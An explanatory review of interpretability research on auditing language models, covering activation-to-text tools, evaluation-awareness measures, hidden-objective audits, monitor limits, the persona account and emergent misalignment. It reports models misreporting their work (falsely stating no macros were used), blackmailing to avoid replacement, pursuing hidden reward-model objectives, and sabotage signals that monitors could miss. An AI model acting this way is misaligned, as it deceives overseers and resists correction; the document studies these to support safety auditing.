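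In a less obvious test, the model had to give an odd number although its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd numbers than steering it in a random direction did. Because the edit didn't name the intended answer, it is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. The test is still a toy example, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

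The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers also introduced in 2026, is simpler. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. As Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain, the lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed table for each layer. In simplified form, it gives each word a score

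score = J₁a₁ + J₂a₂ + … + Jₙaₙ

where the a's are the activations and each J is the average effect of one activation on the model's tendency to produce that word later. Suppose someone asks how many strings Paganini's instrument has. If the model works out the instrument on the way to "four", the lens could show "violin" in a middle layer although the model never writes it.

Some positions produce noisy tables that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and gives little weight to clusters that produce poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Auditors should remember, though, that this weighting favours activity that can be put into words.

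### What the descriptions found

During tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The descriptions only had to suggest where to look, because the researchers could confirm their suspicion in the data.

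In tests, Claude Mythos Preview broke an instruction not to use macros, a type of programming shortcut, and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. Human-readable descriptions of the model's internal representations referred to misleading a grader, but its written output did not mention doing so.

Suspicion of a test is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe what the model believes. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as suspicious if the description of any of them mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses were suspicious by this measure. In 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion.

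This method magnifies small error rates. If a fraction q of descriptions mention a test by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a response is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

so one mistake in 1,000 descriptions is enough to flag about 5 per cent of responses. A comparison with ordinary use is therefore essential. Among 50 of Anthropic's internal coding conversations, the method flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.

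The measure also fell, or stayed the same, when the researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests. But a person would also find the rewritten questions less suspicious, so a human simulator would pass this check too. Steering the activations towards or away from evaluation awareness is a more informative check, because the prompts stay the same. When the researchers did this, the measure moved in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried. This suggests that the verbaliser's output depends on the activations and not only on the situation described in the prompt. The steering results don't show how much evaluation awareness the unaltered model had, and the researchers advise using the measure only for comparisons.

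Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the hidden-objective audit with an AI agent as the auditor. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text, so the features may have served mainly as a way to search the documents. In the repeated audit, neither the sparse autoencoder nor the natural language autoencoder was trained on those documents. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could still identify the objective without seeing any training data, while the sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

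The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it might have supplied the phrase from knowledge in its own weights. But a verbaliser for a later layer, which began with the same knowledge, mentioned individual preferences and not reward models. The output evidently depended on which activations the verbaliser read. An auditor looking for a fault may not care whether a clue came from the activations or the verbaliser's weights, but a monitor that reports a model's internal state at a particular moment has to report what is in the activations.

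Agents that used the readable descriptions found the underlying objective more often but did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits. Agents that could search only the early training data, which included the invented documents, often found the objective almost immediately and gained nothing from the descriptions.

### What the unrecovered part could hide

A score of 0.6 to 0.8 means that 20 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction. Some of that may be irrelevant, but the score measures size and not importance. Suppose a model has an internal signal to sabotage its work, which is on for a share p of inputs and moves the activations by a distance d. If the signal is independent of everything else, its share of the total variation V is

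p(1 − p)d² / V

If p is one in 1,000 and d² equals V, that comes to about 0.1 per cent, so an autoencoder could lose the signal entirely and its score would fall by only 0.001. Korznikov and colleagues showed that this is a practical problem, using a sparse autoencoder that rebuilt most of the variation in artificial activations but missed nearly all the known features.

A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, may also be unable to describe the trigger even when other tools can detect it. The Jacobian lens is selective by design. Pierucci and colleagues note that it picks out representations in a position to influence what the model says, which make up only part of its internal activity. Claude's actual method of adding 36 and 59 might well lie outside that part, since the model described a different method when asked. Representations without any human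 counterpart would be even harder to capture.

Auditors can also miss things that a model could easily express. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. The model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, but the descriptions mentioned this less often than its own text did. The descriptions covered only fifty tokens of a response several thousand tokens long, but even those of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

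The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so using it on every token would take a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents often produce far more.

### From full explanation to monitoring

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has proved tractable. Anthropic now uses these translation tools as the basis for monitors on its deployed models, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

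Audits increasingly need human-readable representations because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

An unreliable monitor can still be useful if it catches failures that people or programs miss when they read the output. Suppose an output monitor catches 80 of 100 sabotage attempts, and an activation monitor catches only 50. Together they catch 90 if 10 of those 50 are among the 20 that the output monitor missed, but only 80 if the output monitor had already caught all 50. Developers would have to measure this overlap, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques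 are still poorly understood.

Some researchers still seek fuller explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers have misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100 per cent of them are after ordinary improvements to the design. Even if he is right, researchers still have to find out how the neurons work together, as they did for the 28 neurons that Llama uses to add.

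In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their more distinctive use was in investigation, where an auditor could find behaviours that further training had hidden by comparing a model's neurons before and after that training. Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge hid the knowledge instead of removing it. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes a similar approach at OpenAI, which starts from the features that change most during a problematic round of training.

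### Shared concepts and different steps

The successful audits depended much more on concepts shared by humans and models than on shared algorithms. To follow up a clue, auditors had to understand concepts such as "Russian speaker", "reward-model bias" or "this is a test", and it helped that models trained on human text represent these concepts in a form that can be put into words. None of these audits required the model to reason as a person would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their descriptions can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model implements.

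In one of their cases, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. To check the steps, the researchers traced the influence of individual features and found that one for numbers ending in 91 outweighed another for numbers ending in 92. A person would be unlikely to describe doing the sum that way, but the researchers could follow a process unlike their own because each feature was readable.

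The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Because the word did not appear earlier, the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned a lie. An auditor who assumed a human sequence of steps would probably have inferred that the model decided to deceive the user and then did so.

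## Whether human-like representations make models easier to align

Human-readable concepts help auditors work out what a model is doing, but developers also have to give the model acceptable aims. In a fictional test like the one Opus 4.6 took, a model can blackmail a man over his affair to stop him from shutting it down. Some models chose to do so even though they recognized it as blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes typical reasoning from these models, including the remark that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail".

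### Concepts and aims

Suppose a model chooses between possible replies by giving each one a score,

score = w × honesty + v × usefulness

where honesty and usefulness are features in its activations, and w and v are fixed weights. If w is positive, the model prefers honest replies. If w is zero, it ignores honesty, and if w is negative, it prefers to deceive. The honesty feature can be the same in all three cases, and equally human-like. A model that prefers to deceive even needs an accurate one, just as a con artist needs to know what an honest person would say.

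Pierucci and colleagues point out that a system's goals can be easy to describe in human terms and still differ from what people intended. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, developers could state an aim in concepts the model shares, but that would not make the model adopt the aim.

Human-like concepts could make a model easier to align. Developers might need fewer examples to convey what they want, and the model might extend those examples to new cases as a person would. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem whether more similar representations lead to more similar behaviour.

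### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, start from a simple model of teaching. Alice and Bob know the same objects, but only Alice can see a new one. She tells Bob where it belongs through comparisons, such as "it is more like the dog than the car". If Bob's representation reverses a share ε of Alice's comparisons, each one gives him only

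1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information. When they always agree, this is one bit. When they disagree on 10 per cent of comparisons, it is 0.53, so Bob needs nearly twice as many. When they disagree on half, Bob learns nothing. But when they disagree on 90 per cent, he again gets 0.53 bits, because he can reverse everything Alice tells him. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which learning is worst at a middling level of agreement.

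To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured how well each network learned new categories from one to 80 labelled examples of each, and how accurate it was on three collections of unusual pictures. The table gives the average for the five networks at each level of agreement with people.

| Pictures | Highest agreement | Closest to average | Lowest agreement |
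|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that often fool networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Learning from few examples followed the same pattern. How far a network's agreement with people was from the average, in either direction, predicted about a fifth of the variation in how well it learned from a single example. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothes and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs people had judged. So a network's agreement with people about everyday objects may tell us little about how it would learn other things, such as moral concepts.

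The low end of the U may also have a different cause from the one in the theory. In the theory, Bob learns well from a teacher he disagrees with only if he reverses more than half of her comparisons, and even the network with the lowest agreement of all 491 may not reverse that many. The networks of one design, BEiT, all had very low agreement and learned well, so their design or training may be responsible.

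A better test is to make a network more human-like and see what changes. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They adjusted a large vision network to match people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate judgements about a much larger collection of photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce those judgements, including their uncertainty.

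Before this training, the networks were especially poor at broad distinctions. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours or textures. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the networks chose the same odd one out as most people in 36 to 57 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. After the training, they did so in 66 to 69 per cent of cases, more often than one person typically agrees with the majority of the others (62 per cent).

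The networks also improved at tasks that didn't involve similarity judgements. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. On photographs that networks often misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These gains are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that human-like categories help networks generalise. But the main results compare each network with its earlier version, so part of the gain may come from copying a capable teacher rather than from the human judgements. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had noticed that networks trained to copy other networks tended both to agree more with people and to learn from fewer examples. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgements contain flaws and contradictions that developers may not want to reproduce.

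### Learning what people approve of

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) extended the same idea from sorting pictures to learning values. The researchers wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or going to a concert with your daughter. Some people rated how similar the actions were, and others rated them from 0 to 100 for morality, honesty, fairness and seven other qualities. On each of 1,000 turns, a simple learning program chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the average human rating. The researchers held back half of the actions to test the program on later.

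The program used similarity to predict rewards, so a low reward for one kind of theft led it to expect low rewards for others. In one version, its predictions for new actions are

predictions = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y lists the rewards it has received, K contains the similarities among the actions it has tried, and K* contains the similarities between those actions and the new ones. The researchers varied how human-like the program was by taking the similarities from 20 different language models.

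More human-like similarities generally led to better choices. The rank correlation between human-likeness and average reward on the new actions was 0.63 when the reward was morality, but −0.24 when it was the difficulty of an action, perhaps because difficulty depends on who is doing it. When Wynn and colleagues based the similarities only on the length of each description, the program chose actions that people had rated below 50 for morality 594 times in its 1,000 turns of learning, compared with 38 times when the similarities came directly from people.

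During the learning phase, more human-like versions of the program earned higher moral rewards but also chose slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues report that most of these actions were borderline and that seriously bad choices became much rarer.

Human-like representations thus helped the program learn values quickly, which matters if a system has to learn from real mistakes. But the program's aim came from the researchers, who built it to seek high rewards. If they had rewarded actions that people condemn, the same representations would have helped it find those about as quickly.

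The effect was also much weaker when nine language models chose the actions themselves. The correlation between human-likeness and moral reward was 0.1, partly because most models rarely chose a bad action. The ratings came from English speakers in the United States, so the study can't show whether the same representations would help a model learn the values of people elsewhere.

### One character among many

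*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) traces a language model's apparent aims to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text. If a story is about a man who is asked to recommend a former colleague for a job he secretly wants himself, predicting the next sentence requires some idea of what he wants and what he might do. The model therefore learns to simulate many characters, most of them human. Later training, on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", selects one of these characters and refines it.

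On this account, people who use a chatbot are mainly dealing with the Assistant, and can reason about its beliefs and aims roughly as they would about a person's. In the strictest version, each training example is evidence about which character is speaking:

P(character | prompt, reply) ∝ P(character) × P(reply | character, prompt)

Suppose an honest programmer is at first 99 times as likely as a malicious one, but the malicious one is 50 times as likely to put a security hole in code without telling the user. One reply containing such a hole then reduces the odds that the programmer is honest from 99:1 to about 2:1. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong, because later training seems to do more than choose among existing characters.

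The account makes testable predictions. A reply should affect the model differently if the prompt changes what the reply implies about the speaker. Descriptions of the Assistant should also change its behaviour, even without demonstrations. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, and the model then answered in German when told to act as Pangolin. The most useful prediction for auditors is that a deceptive Assistant will represent its own deception much as the model represents deception by people in its training text. If so, examples of human deceit could help auditors find deceit by the model.

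Some evidence from inside models supports this. Features for secrecy and flattery activate when a model reads about people with those traits, and injecting these features makes the Assistant secretive or flattering. Another group found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful people. But Marks and colleagues warn that features from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favourable than it is.

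### What may lie behind the character

A rival view is that the network is like a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing a mask. On this view, the network has its own aims, perhaps unlike any person's, and only plays the part of the Assistant. It could drop the part when that served its aims, so even a complete understanding of the Assistant would not be enough to predict what the network does. The view at the other extreme is that the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.

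Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could mislead people without a hidden agent or a dishonest character. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever someone mentions the Olympics. Bob doesn't know what happened, so a monitor that looks for a character who intends to deceive would find nothing, even though the system could have answered as Alice.

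The available evidence mostly counts against the extreme views. When researchers leave out the markers of a conversation, models usually continue a text much as they did before post-training, with no sign of a separate agent. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without these markers, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is not a neutral predictor. In one test, a user says they will give it a harmless probability problem if a coin lands heads and ask it to help poison a city's water if it lands tails. When the text stopped just before the result, the model gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent, even though it was continuing the user's words, not its own. Before its later training, the model usually gave each side a probability of about half across many versions of the test. A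 network with its own aims could produce this result, but so could one in which the Assistant's preferences influence everything it writes.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant explains. They accept that far more reinforcement learning could create aims that belong to no character, since game-playing networks learn to pursue goals without any human examples. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a commentary on their account, applies it to three common alignment techniques and concludes that the effect of each depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from its character.

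### How bad training spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world, though neither has an obvious connection with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

According to the persona account, training a model on secretly sabotaged code makes a malicious character more probable, because someone who sabotages code in secret is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways. Harmless traits spread too. After training to use archaic names for birds, a model gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. The account also explains why the effect disappears when users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The code is the same, but writing it on request suggests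 obedience rather than malice.

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside models. They compared sparse autoencoder features before and after the narrow training and found several that represent badly behaved characters. A "toxic persona" feature had the most influence. Strengthening it in GPT-4o increased the misbehaviour, and suppressing it reduced the misbehaviour. Marks and colleagues add that the feature is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text.

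The model's human-like representation of a bad character both harmed and helped safety in this case. Narrow training affected the model's replies to unrelated questions, which might have stayed harmless if it had stored its coding habit separately. But because the change went through a representation that researchers could recognise, they could use one feature to predict whether a model would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was also enough to restore good behaviour.

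This feature would be less useful against other kinds of misbehaviour, because a model that flatters users or switches from Alice to Bob doesn't have to resemble a toxic character. Good behaviour after the repair doesn't prove that the bad character has gone, since it may only be hidden, like much of the hazardous knowledge in Shone and Dunlap's tests.

### Teaching the reasons

If bad training can spread through a character, good training might too. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with the blackmail test and two similar ones, in which a model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

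They then tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These were much less like the tests, where the AI has to act for itself, yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled them. It was crucial that Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

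Training on the advice also carried over better to a broader automated audit. Training on examples that resembled the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Such training can make a model look safer without making it much safer, and it also spoils the test for detecting the problem. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

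However, Lindsey wrote in the update on Anthropic's interpretability priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This conflicts less with the earlier results than it seems to, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but not that it usually does. They also found that the most obvious training generalised poorly, and they got their best results after trying many sets of examples.

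The researchers' evidence is also limited to a few fictional dilemmas and an automated audit, mostly in older and smaller Claude models, and they can't fully explain why the best methods work. Until an audit on unfamiliar situations shows otherwise, developers would be wise to assume that new training has fixed only the behaviour they tested.

Some results suggest that training can teach a model about a character without making it fully adopt that character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, which never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests.
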